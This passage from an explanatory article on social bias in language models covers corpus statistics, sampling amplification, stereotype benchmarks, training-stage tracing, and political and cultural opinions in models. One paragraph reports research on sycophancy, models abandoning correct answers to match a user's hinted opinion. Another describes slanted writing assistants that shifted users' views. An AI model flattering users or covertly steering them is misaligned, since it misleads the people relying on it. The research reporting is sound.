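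A model trained on these sentences would learn something close to the raw ratio of four "she" to one "he". The PMI gap of three bits corresponds to a ratio of eight to one, because PMI adjusts for "he" being twice as common overall. The two measures can even give opposite results. If "librarian" also appears in 1,000 sentences, 200 of them with "she" and 250 with "he", its PMI is +1 for "she" and only +0.3 for "he". By PMI, "librarian" is more strongly associated with "she", but a model trained on the corpus would still write "he" more often.

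Under-representation makes associations easier to distort. Suppose a hateful website publishes five sentences calling an ethnic group thieves, and no other sentences in a million-sentence corpus contain both the group's name and "thieves", which appears in 200 sentences overall. If the group's name appears in 50,000 sentences, we would expect ten sentences to contain both words by chance, so five give a pointwise mutual information (PMI) of −1 bit. If the name appears in only 50 sentences, we would expect 0.01, and the same five give a PMI of about +9 bits. A model may learn little from five sentences, but in thehateful website's case they make up a tenth of the text about the smaller group, and only 45 other sentences mention it.

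### How generation can amplify a skew

A trained model produces probabilities, and separate software uses them to pick each token. If the software picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, a 70/30 split between "he" and "she" remains 70/30 over many texts. Developers often favour the likelier tokens instead, because this makes the writing more coherent. The usual control is a number called the temperature, *T*. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescales the results to add up to 1:

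new *p*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) ÷ Σ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

A sampling temperature of 0.5 squares each pronoun's probability, so 0.7 becomes 0.49 and 0.3 becomes 0.09. Rescaling them to add up to 100% gives 84% and 16%. If the software always picks the most likely token, the less likely pronoun never appears.

| Split in the model's probabilities | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 0.5 | Always the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
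| 55/45 | 57/43 | 60/40 | 100/0 |
| 70/30 | 77/23 | 84/16 | 100/0 |
| 90/10 | 96/4 | 99/1 | 100/0 |

Another common setting, top-p sampling, drops the least likely tokens. With top-p at 0.9, the software keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a combined probability of 90%. If "he" alone has a probability of 92%, the software drops "she".

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) checked how closely a real model's output follows its corpus. They chose OLMo 7B, an early model in the Allen Institute's Olmo series, because its pretraining corpus, Dolma, is public. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved 100,000 documents that mention it and counted the gendered words in the same sentences. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones, with "homemaker" the highest at 84.8% female. In most occupations, women's share of the text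 was also below their share of the US workforce.

The base model then completed 23 sentence openings for each occupation, such as "On a typical day, the plumber", with 50 completions at each of four sampling settings. The model's output largely followed the corpus, but women's share was on average 8.5 percentage points lower. The gap was 15.7 points in farming, fishing and forestry. Cleaning was the only sector in which women's share was higher in the output than in the corpus.

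Part of this 8.5-point amplification may come from the way Thaler and colleagues counted. In the corpus they counted individual gendered words, but they counted a generated text only if all its gendered words were of one gender. Suppose 70% of gendered words are male in both the corpus and the generated texts, and each generated text has two such words whose genders are independent. Then 49% of the texts are entirely male and 9% entirely female, so the texts they count split 84/16 even though the model has not amplified the bias. Most pronouns in a short text refer to the same person, so the real distortion is smaller than in this example.

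The sampling settings made little practical difference. Statistical models that included both the setting and the type of prompt explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share. This is compatible with the arithmetic above, since the lowest temperature, 0.7, moves a 70/30 split by only seven points, while occupations differ from one another by tens of points. None of the four settings always picked the most likely token, so the experiment doesn't test the case in which amplification should be greatest.

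### How researchers score stereotypes

Few researchers can generate and check millions of texts for every model they study, so most compare the probabilities that a model assigns to sentences from a fixed set. The two best-known sets are CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet.

Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*, asked crowdworkers in the United States to write pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. For example, one sentence might say that old people can't learn new tricks, and its twin would say the same of young people. After other workers had checked the pairs, 1,508 remained, covering nine categories that include race, age, religion and disability. The stereotype score is simple:

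stereotype score = pairs in which the stereotyped sentence is more probable ÷ all pairs

CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model prefers the more stereotyped of two sentences, so a model with no overall leaning should score 50%. BERT scored 60.5%, RoBERTa 64.1% and ALBERT 67.0%. Nangia and colleagues suspected that training on OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, had raised RoBERTa's score. But ALBERT scored highest after training on the same Wikipedia and book text as BERT. Among these three models, size and design may therefore have mattered more than the source of the text.

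*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) covers gender, profession, race and religion. In the part researchers use most, the group stays the same and the description changes, so that someone's mother is either "overbearing" or "accomplished". Each item also has a nonsensical third option. A model that often rates this option above both sensible ones models the language too poorly for its stereotype score to mean much.

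Comparing the probabilities of whole sentences picks up differences unrelated to stereotypes. A sentence about John may be more probable than one about Shaniqua simply because the name John is more common. Nangia and colleagues avoided much of this problem by scoring only the words that the two sentences share, given the words that differ. This works for models like BERT, which predict a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. Nangia and colleagues knew of no practical equivalent for the models behind chatbots, which process text from left to right. For those models, researchers therefore usually compare the probabilities of whole sentences, adjusted for length.

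The sentences also have problems. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and two similar benchmarks and found that they often leave unclear what they are measuring. Even the examples that Nangia and colleagues printed have flaws. One pair contrasts the claim that mentally ill people love to torture people with the same claim about white people, so it compares a disability with a race. Another replaces "the Middle East" with "the Canada", so a model that has learned grammar will favour the stereotyped version. Crowdworkers who checked samples accepted 80% of the CrowS-Pairs items and 62% of the StereoSet ones. A French team corrected many of the English CrowS-Pairs in 2022, and later studies often use its version.

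Both sets test short, isolated sentences. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that CrowS-Pairs concentrates on American stereotypes. It would therefore miss contempt for a caste in India, for example. The score counts how often a model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability than its counterpart, even if the difference is tiny, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of the model's output is stereotyped.

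### When the bias appears

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, used both benchmarks to follow bias from the start of pretraining to the finished assistant. They tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. These came from the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and two other families of small models.

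The table shows the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on the corrected CrowS-Pairs, alongside its results on a test of school science questions.

| Point in training | All pairs | Gender pairs | Religion pairs | Science questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1% | 56.9% | 20.7% | 23.7% |
| 0.5% of pretraining | 54.9% | 59.7% | 34.2% | 25.5% |
| 6.8% of pretraining | 58.1% | 63.4% | 43.2% | 32.0% |
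| Half of pretraining | 58.5% | 61.9% | 42.3% | 35.6% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% | 64.7% | 43.2% | 37.0% |
| After post-training | 59.7% | 65.6% | 44.1% | 41.0% |

Yahia and colleagues say the model acquired its bias in the first 130,000 steps, or 6.82% of pretraining. Almost nine tenths of the rise in the overall score had occurred by then, and about two thirds had occurred in the first 0.5% of pretraining. The score also rose early in the larger OLMo 2 models and in Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI trained on the Pile. But 6.82% of pretraining is still about 270 billion tokens, slightly more than the entire Pile.

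In the first row, an untrained model scored 20.7% on the religion pairs even though it can't hold stereotypes, so 50% is a poor neutral mark for this method. The low score is probably due to the adjustment for length, which divides each sentence's log-probability by its number of bytes (roughly, letters). An untrained model gives every token about the same low probability, so a sentence with longer tokens gets a higher log-probability per byte. "Christians" is longer than "Jews", so the sentence about Christians scores higher. The change in the score during training is therefore more informative than its distance from 50%. The religion score more than doubled to 43.2%, and ending below 50% doesn't mean that the model leans against religious stereotypes.

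To test whether the bias reflects the corpus, Yahia and colleagues calculated PMI in samples of the models' own training text. They counted two words as occurring together if they were within 40 words of each other. For a sentence describing Italy as full of either lazy or diligent people, they took the difference:

ΔPMI = PMI(Italy, lazy) − PMI(Italy, diligent)

They then checked whether the model leaned more towards the stereotype on items with a higher ΔPMI, after controlling for sentence length and word frequency. Controlling for word frequency matters most for groups that the corpus seldom mentions. If a group's name never appears near either adjective, the smoothed ΔPMI they used depends only on which adjective is more common.

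The correlation was absent before training. From step 2,000 onwards, after about four billion tokens, it was consistently positive for both the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and Pythia, on both benchmarks. It rose while the models were learning to predict text and then stayed fairly level. In the finished base models, it was positive for most types of bias. Yahia and colleagues suggest that a model learns stereotypes as one kind of frequent word pattern among many, as the training objective would lead one to expect.

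They also report that the stereotype score and a measure of language skill rise together, with a correlation of about 0.9 across checkpoints for CrowS-Pairs. This is weaker evidence of a link than it sounds, because almost any two quantities that climb quickly and then level off will correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated. The comparison between individual items is more convincing because it covers which stereotypes a model learned, not just when it learned them.

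### Different data, different seeds

If the corpus causes the bias, models trained on different corpora should have different bias scores. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 one-billion-parameter models that the Allen Institute had trained, each on a different mixture of data but with the same design and budget of 100 billion tokens. Scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 59.4% to 63.7% on StereoSet. All 25 models leaned towards stereotypes on both benchmarks, though the model with the lowest CrowS-Pairs score leaned only slightly on that benchmark.

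Some of that range is due to chance. Training starts from random numbers and takes the text in a random order, both of which depend on a number called the seed. Ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters, identical except for their seeds, scored between 48.8% and 52.8% on CrowS-Pairs. The standard deviation was 1.2 percentage points across seeds, compared with 1.8 across data mixtures. If the larger models vary with the seed as much as these smaller ones, seeds alone could produce almost half of the variance between mixtures.

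Scores for single categories are even less stable. Scores for physical appearance ranged from 45.8% to 65.3% across the ten seeds. Yahia and colleagues take this as a sign that overall scores hide large differences, but the category has only 72 pairs. If each model had chosen by coin toss, the ten scores would typically have spread over about 18 points, close to the 19 observed. A developer who found a low score in such a small category could easily think the model had improved when the score was due to chance.

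One change to the data, keeping only educational pages, lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by more than differences between random seeds could easily explain. The model trained on DCLM, the filtered Common Crawl corpus, scored 59.2%. Keeping only the 10% of DCLM's pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated most educational lowered the score to 55.4%, and keeping only the top 3% lowered it to 52.0%. Educational pages probably contain fewer casual generalizations about groups of people. The StereoSet score fell much less, from 61.9% to 60.0%. The same classifier also selects text with hardly any African American Language, so a lower stereotype score can come with a narrower range of writers.

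Other changes did little or had mixed effects. Removing Reddit from Dolma barely changed the overall CrowS-Pairs score, from 56.2% to 56.3%. It moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but the race scores in opposite directions. A different quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points on one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 on another. Stereotypes are probably so widespread in English text that a model can still learn them after any one source is removed.

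### What post-training changes

Post-training barely affected the stereotype scores in the tracing study. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 went through three further stages of training: on example conversations, on preferences between answers given by people and models, and on tasks with checkable solutions. Its CrowS-Pairs score stayed between 59% and 60% throughout.

Yahia and colleagues also compared how strongly three small models leaned toward stereotyped sentences before and after post-training. They measured the leaning as the average difference in log-probability per token between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences. In the OLMo 2 base model, the difference for gender was 0.24, which makes the stereotyped version of a typical ten-token sentence about 11 times as probable as the counter-stereotyped one. After post-training, the leaning on race was 2% to 4% weaker in all three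 models, but these changes were within the margin of error. The leaning on professions was 14% stronger in OLMo 2, 10% stronger in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and 9% weaker in Meta's Llama 3.2.

To see whether the internal workings had changed, they used a technique called activation patching. They ran each sentence through a model normally, then again with random noise added to the word for the group. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one internal state from the normal run. They measured how much of the original leaning came back:

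share recovered = (restored leaning − noisy leaning) ÷ (normal leaning − noisy leaning)

A value of 1 means that restoring this one state brings back the full effect of the group word. The states that mattered were in much the same places before and after post-training. States from the base model worked almost as well in the assistant as the assistant's own, and vice versa. At the position examined most closely, swapping the source changed the share of the effect recovered by at most 0.024.

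The same experiment gives another reason to be careful with the benchmarks. In OLMo 2, adding noise to the group word reduced the measured bias by only 40% for gender and about half for race and profession. Either the noise left the word partly readable to the model, or much of the measured bias had nothing to do with the group. For example, "overbearing" might fit the rest of the sentence better than "accomplished", no matter who the sentence is about.

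The associations also seem to be spread across many parts of a model. In D'Souza (2026), *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, a classifier could use a small set of neurons in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 to tell stereotyped sentences from their opposites. But switching off the most influential neurons hardly changed how likely the models were to produce stereotypes, which suggests that other parts of the models contribute too.

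Thaler and colleagues found a much larger effect of post-training in two assistants built on the same OLMo 7B base model. The one trained on example conversations mentioned women 10.5 percentage points more often than they appear in the corpus. The one with additional training on preferences mentioned them 27.1 points more often than they appear in the corpus, and for most occupations it wrote about women more often than men.

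These results conflict less than they appear to. Yahia and colleagues measured the probabilities of prewritten sentences, whereas Thaler and colleagues examined the people a model generates when asked for a description. A model may assign a low probability to "she" in a sentence about a plumber, yet describe a woman when a user asks for a profile of a plumber. The old pattern also remained visible in the preference-trained assistant, where women's share rose by 52 points in the sciences but by only 10 in construction and 7 in installation and repair.

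Some of the difference may also come from the prompts. The base model completed unfinished sentences, while the assistants answered requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a plumber". Thaler and colleagues had little choice, because the base model can't reliably follow requests. As a result, they can't separate the effect of post-training from that of the prompts' wording.

Simple copying doesn't explain the assistants' output either. In the example conversations, 61% of the gendered words near occupations were male, so a model that copied them would still write mostly about men. The preference data, which pairs better answers with worse ones, may explain the output. The better answers were less skewed towards men, with an average imbalance of 12.8% against 20.4% for the worse ones. Preference training pushes a model towards the better answers and away from the worse ones, so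 a small but consistent difference between them can make the model's output less skewed towards men than either set of answers.

Post-training can also introduce biases. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studied models that change a correct answer because of a hint in the prompt, such as a user's stated opinion. Base models almost never did this, but they had a weak internal trace of the tendency, which post-training made three to five times as strong. The finding that pretraining is the main source of social stereotypes therefore doesn't extend to every kind of bias.

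### Cause, correlation and size

The mathematics of the loss function shows what a perfectly trained model of any size would do, but not how closely real models approach that behavior or whether they learn a particular stereotype from the sentences researchers count. The PMI results fit the explanation but are correlational. Most large English corpora probably contain similar associations, so word counts from the Pile might predict OLMo 2's biases about as well as counts from its own corpus do. Comparing the two would show how much the correlation depends on the model's own training data.

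Experiments that change the training text and retrain the model give stronger evidence. One such experiment, the comparison of 25 data mixtures, shows that the choice of text matters somewhat, at least on CrowS-Pairs. Yahia and colleagues also cite work by Pythia's developers on how the frequency of gendered terms in the training text affects a model's gender bias. Similar experiments exist for toxic text and political leanings. For most of the other categories, including age, disability and religion, the evidence in these studies is a correlation or a score that varies with the data mixture. Activation patching can establish causes within a trained model, but it can't identify the training text responsible.

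Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective remedies need to act during pretraining, but their timing results don't establish this. If the mixture of text stays the same, further training would do little to change a model that has already matched the corpus's frequencies, so its score would level off even if the bias were easy to reverse. Testing whether early learning is hard to undo would require switching to more balanced text halfway through and seeing whether the score falls. The study's post-training also left stereotypes in place, but it aimed mainly to make the models helpful and accurate, so this result is weak evidence about training designed to remove stereotypes.

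Some of these findings from small models are more likely than others to hold for larger ones. The tracing study includes no model above 13 billion parameters, and its internal comparisons use models with 1 to 1.5 billion. A larger model can fit the corpus more closely, so it should learn at least as many of the associations. But it can also use context better, so it may rely less on a stereotype when a passage gives the facts. Generated answers would test this, but the small models did not give usable ones. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, the OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters tended to pick the same answer letter regardless of the question, even after post-training.

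The post-training result is the least likely to carry over to leading chatbots, because their developers put far more work into post-training than went into these small open models. Pretraining and post-training are also becoming harder to separate. Alibaba used already post-trained models to filter Qwen2.5's pretraining text and to write some of it, so even the base model learned partly from data shaped by earlier post-training.

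## Whose social norms and opinions does a model pick up?

English speakers write "woman doctor" far more readily than "man doctor". Few of them mean anything by it, but a model trained on millions of such phrases learns to treat male doctors as the default. Training text conveys norms indirectly, through phrasing like this, and opinions more openly, through the arguments people make. Researchers have found traces of both in trained models. The evidence on norms is firmer, because most studies of opinions rely on multiple-choice surveys, which are poorly suited to models.

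### Marked and unmarked groups

Linguists call a word marked if it carries an extra label, as "lioness" does and "lion" doesn't. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, apply the distinction to people. Writers tend to treat members of a dominant group as the default and to label everyone else. American texts, for example, usually mention a person's race only if the person isn't white. A related habit, called reporting bias, is leaving out whatever readers will assume anyway. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (2024) notes that the two habits overlap, and cites earlier work in which reporting bias distorted models' estimates of rare events.

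Suppose a corpus mentions a doctor 1,000 times, and half of these mentions refer to women. Writers use "woman doctor" for 20% of the women and "man doctor" for 1% of the men. The corpus then contains "woman doctor" 100 times, "man doctor" 5 times, and plain "doctor" 895 times. Of those 895 plain mentions, 495 (55%) refer to men, so "he" is the better prediction after plain "doctor", even though half of all the mentions refer to women.

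The same default affects the word "person". *Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2021) describes this effect in models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. "A person prepared a meal" implies neither "He prepared a meal" nor "She prepared a meal". Models correctly treat the "she" sentence as undecided but lean towards accepting the "he" sentence.

Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, found this default in web text itself. They used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that an algorithm computed for each word from its neighbours in 630 billion words of Common Crawl. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. On a similarity score with a maximum of 1, "scientist" scores 0.767 with "researcher" and 0.036 with "instead". The 30 words for people they tested, such as "somebody"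 and "humanity", were closer to words for men than to words for women by 0.465 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Words for women were also closer to traits that raters thought typical of women than to traits they thought typical of men, while words for men were about equally close to both. This asymmetry is what one would expect if men count as people in general and women as a special case.

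A default becomes an exclusionary norm when it excludes everyone else, as when a family is defined as a married couple with children. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) suggests that the way a language model picks words may be partly responsible. A model that always picks the most likely wording will never describe any other kind of family, even if 40% of the descriptions in the corpus do. The paper also acknowledges that defaults are often useful. Guessing that someone called Ludwig is a man is usually right, and a model that did not make such guesses would be worse at many tasks.

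### The characters that models invent

Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe imaginary people of 15 combinations of race and gender. Each model wrote 90 descriptions per combination, for a total of 2,700. The researchers then identified words that were significantly more common for a marked group than for white people, for men, or for both. The models described Black women as strong and resilient, and Asian women as petite and graceful. They used more words from a published list of racial stereotypes than people did when given the same kind of request, but only flattering ones such as "tall" and "athletic", so a toxicity classifier would not flag the descriptions.

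These patterns persisted in later models. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found "resilience" in descriptions of Black people, "heritage" in those of non-white groups generally, and "faith" in those of Middle Eastern people. Such words were less common when the prompt used a name instead of an ethnic label or was framed as an interview. The wording of the request may therefore cause part of the problem, since "describe a Black woman" is itself a marked phrase. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) reports similar stereotyping by nationality and very repetitive plots in 11,800 stories by OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini.

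In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) tested models for bias using stories about talking animals, because developers are unlikely to have trained models specifically to avoid bias in such stories. Six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, continued a line in which an animal, such as a bear or a cat, says it must go to the river, the farm, the kitchen or the store. The researchers compared the pronouns in the resulting 23,800 stories with those in 1,327 stories that people had written from almost the same opening.

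| Writer | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39.9% | 13.4% | 46.7% |
| Six models | 40.6% | 2.2% | 57.2% |

The models wrote about male animals as often as people did, but replaced female animals with neutral ones. Among animals with a gender, the female share was 25% in people's stories and 5% in the models'. Finkley and colleagues suspect that post-training has taught models to avoid gender where they can. They suspect this partly because models from the same company differ so much. GPT-5.1, the newer of the two OpenAI models, made 65.2% of its animals male. If post-training is the cause, it removed female animals and left male as the default gender. The human writers were readers of a data-journalism site who chose to take part, so the share of their animals that were female, 13.4%, may not be typical, but it would have to be very unusual to explain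 a sixfold difference from the models.

### Moral judgements in BERT

Norms about conduct also leave a trace. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for one in BERT. BERT turns a sentence into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. The researchers put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and calculated the direction in which the resulting points differed most. They called this the moral direction, and scored any new phrase by how far its point lies along it:

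score = **u** · **m**

Here **u** is the list of numbers that represents the phrase, and **m** is the moral direction. After rescaling, "killing people" scores −1.0, "killing time" 0.4 and "greeting my friend" 0.8.

Researchers put 117 such questions to 29 students and 234 online workers from various countries, who answered yes or no. BERT's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the students' answers and 0.79 with the online workers', so they account for about 60% of the variation in each. On some questions, though, the scores differed widely from people's answers. Eating meat scored −0.6, while the students were evenly split and most online workers approved. Having a gun for self-defence scored −0.7, which matched the students exactly but not the online workers, who were evenly split.

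The researchers supplied some of the moral information themselves by choosing verbs that earlier work had already rated as good, bad or neutral. With randomly chosen verbs, the correlation was moderate at best and sometimes absent. The experiment therefore shows that someone who knows what to look for can extract information about what people approve of from BERT's numbers, but not that BERT applies a moral code when it processes text. Schramowski and colleagues also caution that the norms come from an unknown group of writers and probably reflect English-speaking cultures.

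### Partisan training text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested whether particular text gives a model its views. They continued pretraining separate copies of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, each on one of six collections of similar size. Each collection held left-wing, centrist or right-wing text from either news sites or Reddit. Before training, they used a classifier to remove hateful posts, so that any effect would come from ordinary political writing.

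They measured the result with the political compass test, which scores agreement or disagreement with 62 statements on a social and an economic scale, each from −10 to 10. They had RoBERTa fill the gap in "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "oppose". Left-wing text generally moved the models left and right-wing text moved them right. The largest shift they describe was RoBERTa's move from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale after training on left-wing Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, and news text moved it by 0.64. Adding more partisan text or repeating it did not push the model to the extremes.

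Feng and colleagues then trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, using the same labelled examples for each. The table gives each version's detection scores, where higher is better.

| Target of the hate | Left-wing news | Left-wing Reddit | Right-wing news | Right-wing Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
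| Women | 86.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

The models trained on left-wing text were one to two points better at detecting hate against Black and LGBTQ+ people. Feng and colleagues also say that right-leaning models did better for dominant groups such as men and white people, but the figures only partly support this, because the model trained on right-wing Reddit had the lowest score for men. The breakdown by group also has no error margins, and repeated runs of the same model varied by up to 0.7 points even on the full test sets. The experiment is good evidence that clean but partisan text changes a model's answers, but weaker evidence that the change matters much for detecting hate.

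A developer training from scratch mixes all these kinds of text, so the balance between them matters, and it is shifting. Neutral news sites block AI crawlers far more often than partisan ones. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets and Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) report that the share of hyperpartisan material in FineWeb rose by 29% for right-wing sources and 19% for left-wing ones between 2020 and 2025.

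### Value lock

Writers used to call any doctor or lawyer "he", and many now write "she" or "they". *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* warns that value-lock could slow such changes if people copy the wording of a model trained on older text and their writing then enters the next training corpus.

Feng and colleagues found signs that models pick up the politics of the period their training text comes from. They split their collections of partisan text at 20 January 2017, the day Donald Trump first took office, and trained separate models on the earlier and later text. In most cases, the model trained on the later text was further from the political centre.

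In 2021, Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain models often enough to keep up with changes in language. Developers now release new models several times a year, so a model's age matters less than it did, but new corpora still contain old pages. Olmo 3's developers started from 104 crawls. If each crawl supplied the same amount of text, and a new term had completely replaced an old one in the last 12 crawls, the old term would still appear in 88% of the relevant passages. Developers can correct this by giving recent pages more weight, but that won't help when a movement left few written traces. Bender and colleagues point out that news outlets often ignore peaceful protests and cover violent ones.

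### Which Americans do models agree with?

Opinion polls offer a way to compare a model's views with those of real people. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer, and compared these with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. For each question, the score is:

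alignment = 1 − *W* ÷ (*N* − 1)

*N* is the number of answers on the scale, and *W* is the average number of steps the model's answers would have to move to match the group's. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always picks the next answer down scores 0.67, and one that always picks "not at all" scores 0.

| Group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (after post-training) |
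|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The opinions expressed by base models were closest to those of moderates and people on low incomes, while those expressed by OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to those of liberals, the well-off and the well-educated. But text-davinci-003 matched every group in the table, including liberals, less well than the base model did. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, so it exaggerated liberal opinion. For example, it expressed approval of Joe Biden over 99% of the time, although real Democrats are more divided. All nine models poorly matched the opinions of people aged 65 and over, widowed people and those who often attend religious services.

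The finding about base models is less solid than it looks. A model that answers at random gives each of four answers a probability of 25%. Its similarity score is 1 with a group split evenly across the answers, but only 0.5 with a group that unanimously chooses one end of the scale. Random answers therefore appear to represent whichever group is most divided. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this largely explained the result. Models favoured certain positions and letters, such as "A", and their responses became close to random once the researchers shuffled the order of the answers. Santurkar and colleagues had also varied the order, but reported that their results held up. The sharp answers of text-davinci-003 are harder to attribute to chance, but they reflect post-training more than the corpus.

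### Countries and languages

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to 2,556 questions from international surveys, which they put to one of Anthropic's post-trained models. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some countries in Europe and South America. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

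The researchers then asked the model how someone from a particular country would answer. Its answers moved towards that country's, but sometimes overshot. About 31% of Russians consider sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, the same share as in the United States. When asked how a Russian would answer, the model gave that view a probability of 73.9% and generated the explanation that Russians hold traditional family values. It gave "morally acceptable" a probability of 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians chose it.

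Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring the answers closer to those of people who speak these languages. A likely reason, according to Nicholas and Bhatia's *Lost in Translation* (2023), is that models trained mostly on English carry its associations into other languages. Such a model might link the Basque word for dove, "uso", with peace, though in Basque it can be an insult. But in 2024, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues had models simulate survey respondents in Egypt and the United States, and found that the simulated answers matched real ones better when the prompt was in the country's main language. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old.

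Newer models still make poor stand-ins for survey respondents. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, answer questions on eight issues as 640 invented people with realistic ages, regions and levels of education. All six failed to reproduce the answers of the real population. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) reviews the work since 2023 and finds that describing a group to a model brings its answers closer to the group's, but they still don't match and depend heavily on how the question is asked. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) scores models on the whole spread of opinion within a group, not just the most common answer, to avoid rewarding caricature.

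Surveys also force a model to give answers that a user might never see. When Durmus and colleagues let their model write freely about sex between unmarried people, its response included a statement that it had no personal beliefs on the subject. A leaning in a model's multiple-choice probabilities may therefore disappear in conversation, or may appear more subtly, for example in which arguments the model mentions first.

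### Do the views reach users?

Experiments on writing assistants suggest that a model's slant can influence what its users write and think. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to argue for one side by suggesting text as they typed. Their posts leaned toward that side, as did their own attitudes in a survey afterwards. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later found the same with 2,582 people and other political issues. Most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were biased, and warning them did not reduce the effect.

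In both studies the researchers built in the bias, so the results don't show how an ordinary assistant affects people. Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant without an assigned opinion. They gave 118 people in India and the United States writing tasks about their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions pushed the Indian participants towards Western styles of writing and saved the Americans more effort than the Indians. This result is closer to the worry about exclusionary norms, because nobody had told the model to prefer American habits. The study was small, and it didn't measure whether the participants' beliefs changed along with their writing.

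### Whose norms should a model reflect?

Post-training makes it hard to trace an opinion to the corpus. The people who rated answers for Durmus and colleagues' model were mostly North American, and the workers who rated answers for an early OpenAI assistant included almost nobody over 65. Either group could have produced the leanings that the surveys found. Developers can also train a model to counter such leanings. Anthropic had already trained its model on principles that encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States, but its answers were still closest to those of Americans and their allies.

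There is also no neutral corpus to use instead. Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, objects that Bender and colleagues want models to reflect their own view of how the world should be. He calls this a political position, largely North American and left-leaning. He argues that models should also be allowed to reflect language as people use it, including slurs and phrases like "woman doctors". Historians need such a model to study old texts, and a moderation tool can't recognise slurs if its training data contained none. He thinks developers should usually deal with unwanted output in the finished application.

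Goldberg is right that someone has to choose, and that the choice depends on the use. But his alternative is less neutral than it sounds, because a web corpus isn't a fair sample of how people use language. A reader made this point in a reply to his essay, and the representation ratios for Tamil and Tagalog support it. A model that faithfully reflects its corpus reflects the people who publish most and the filters developers happened to apply.

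Matching public opinion isn't an obvious goal either. No single set of answers can agree with both Democrats and Republicans on abortion, and a model that matched the whole population would also reproduce its racism. For these reasons, Santurkar and colleagues advise against treating their scores as a target. A developer could instead state whose norms a product should follow and test it against those norms. A tool for studying old newspapers should reproduce their writers' default assumptions, but there is no good reason for a tool that writes bedtime stories to make 95% of its gendered animals male.

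## Who is harmed by the trained models, and how?

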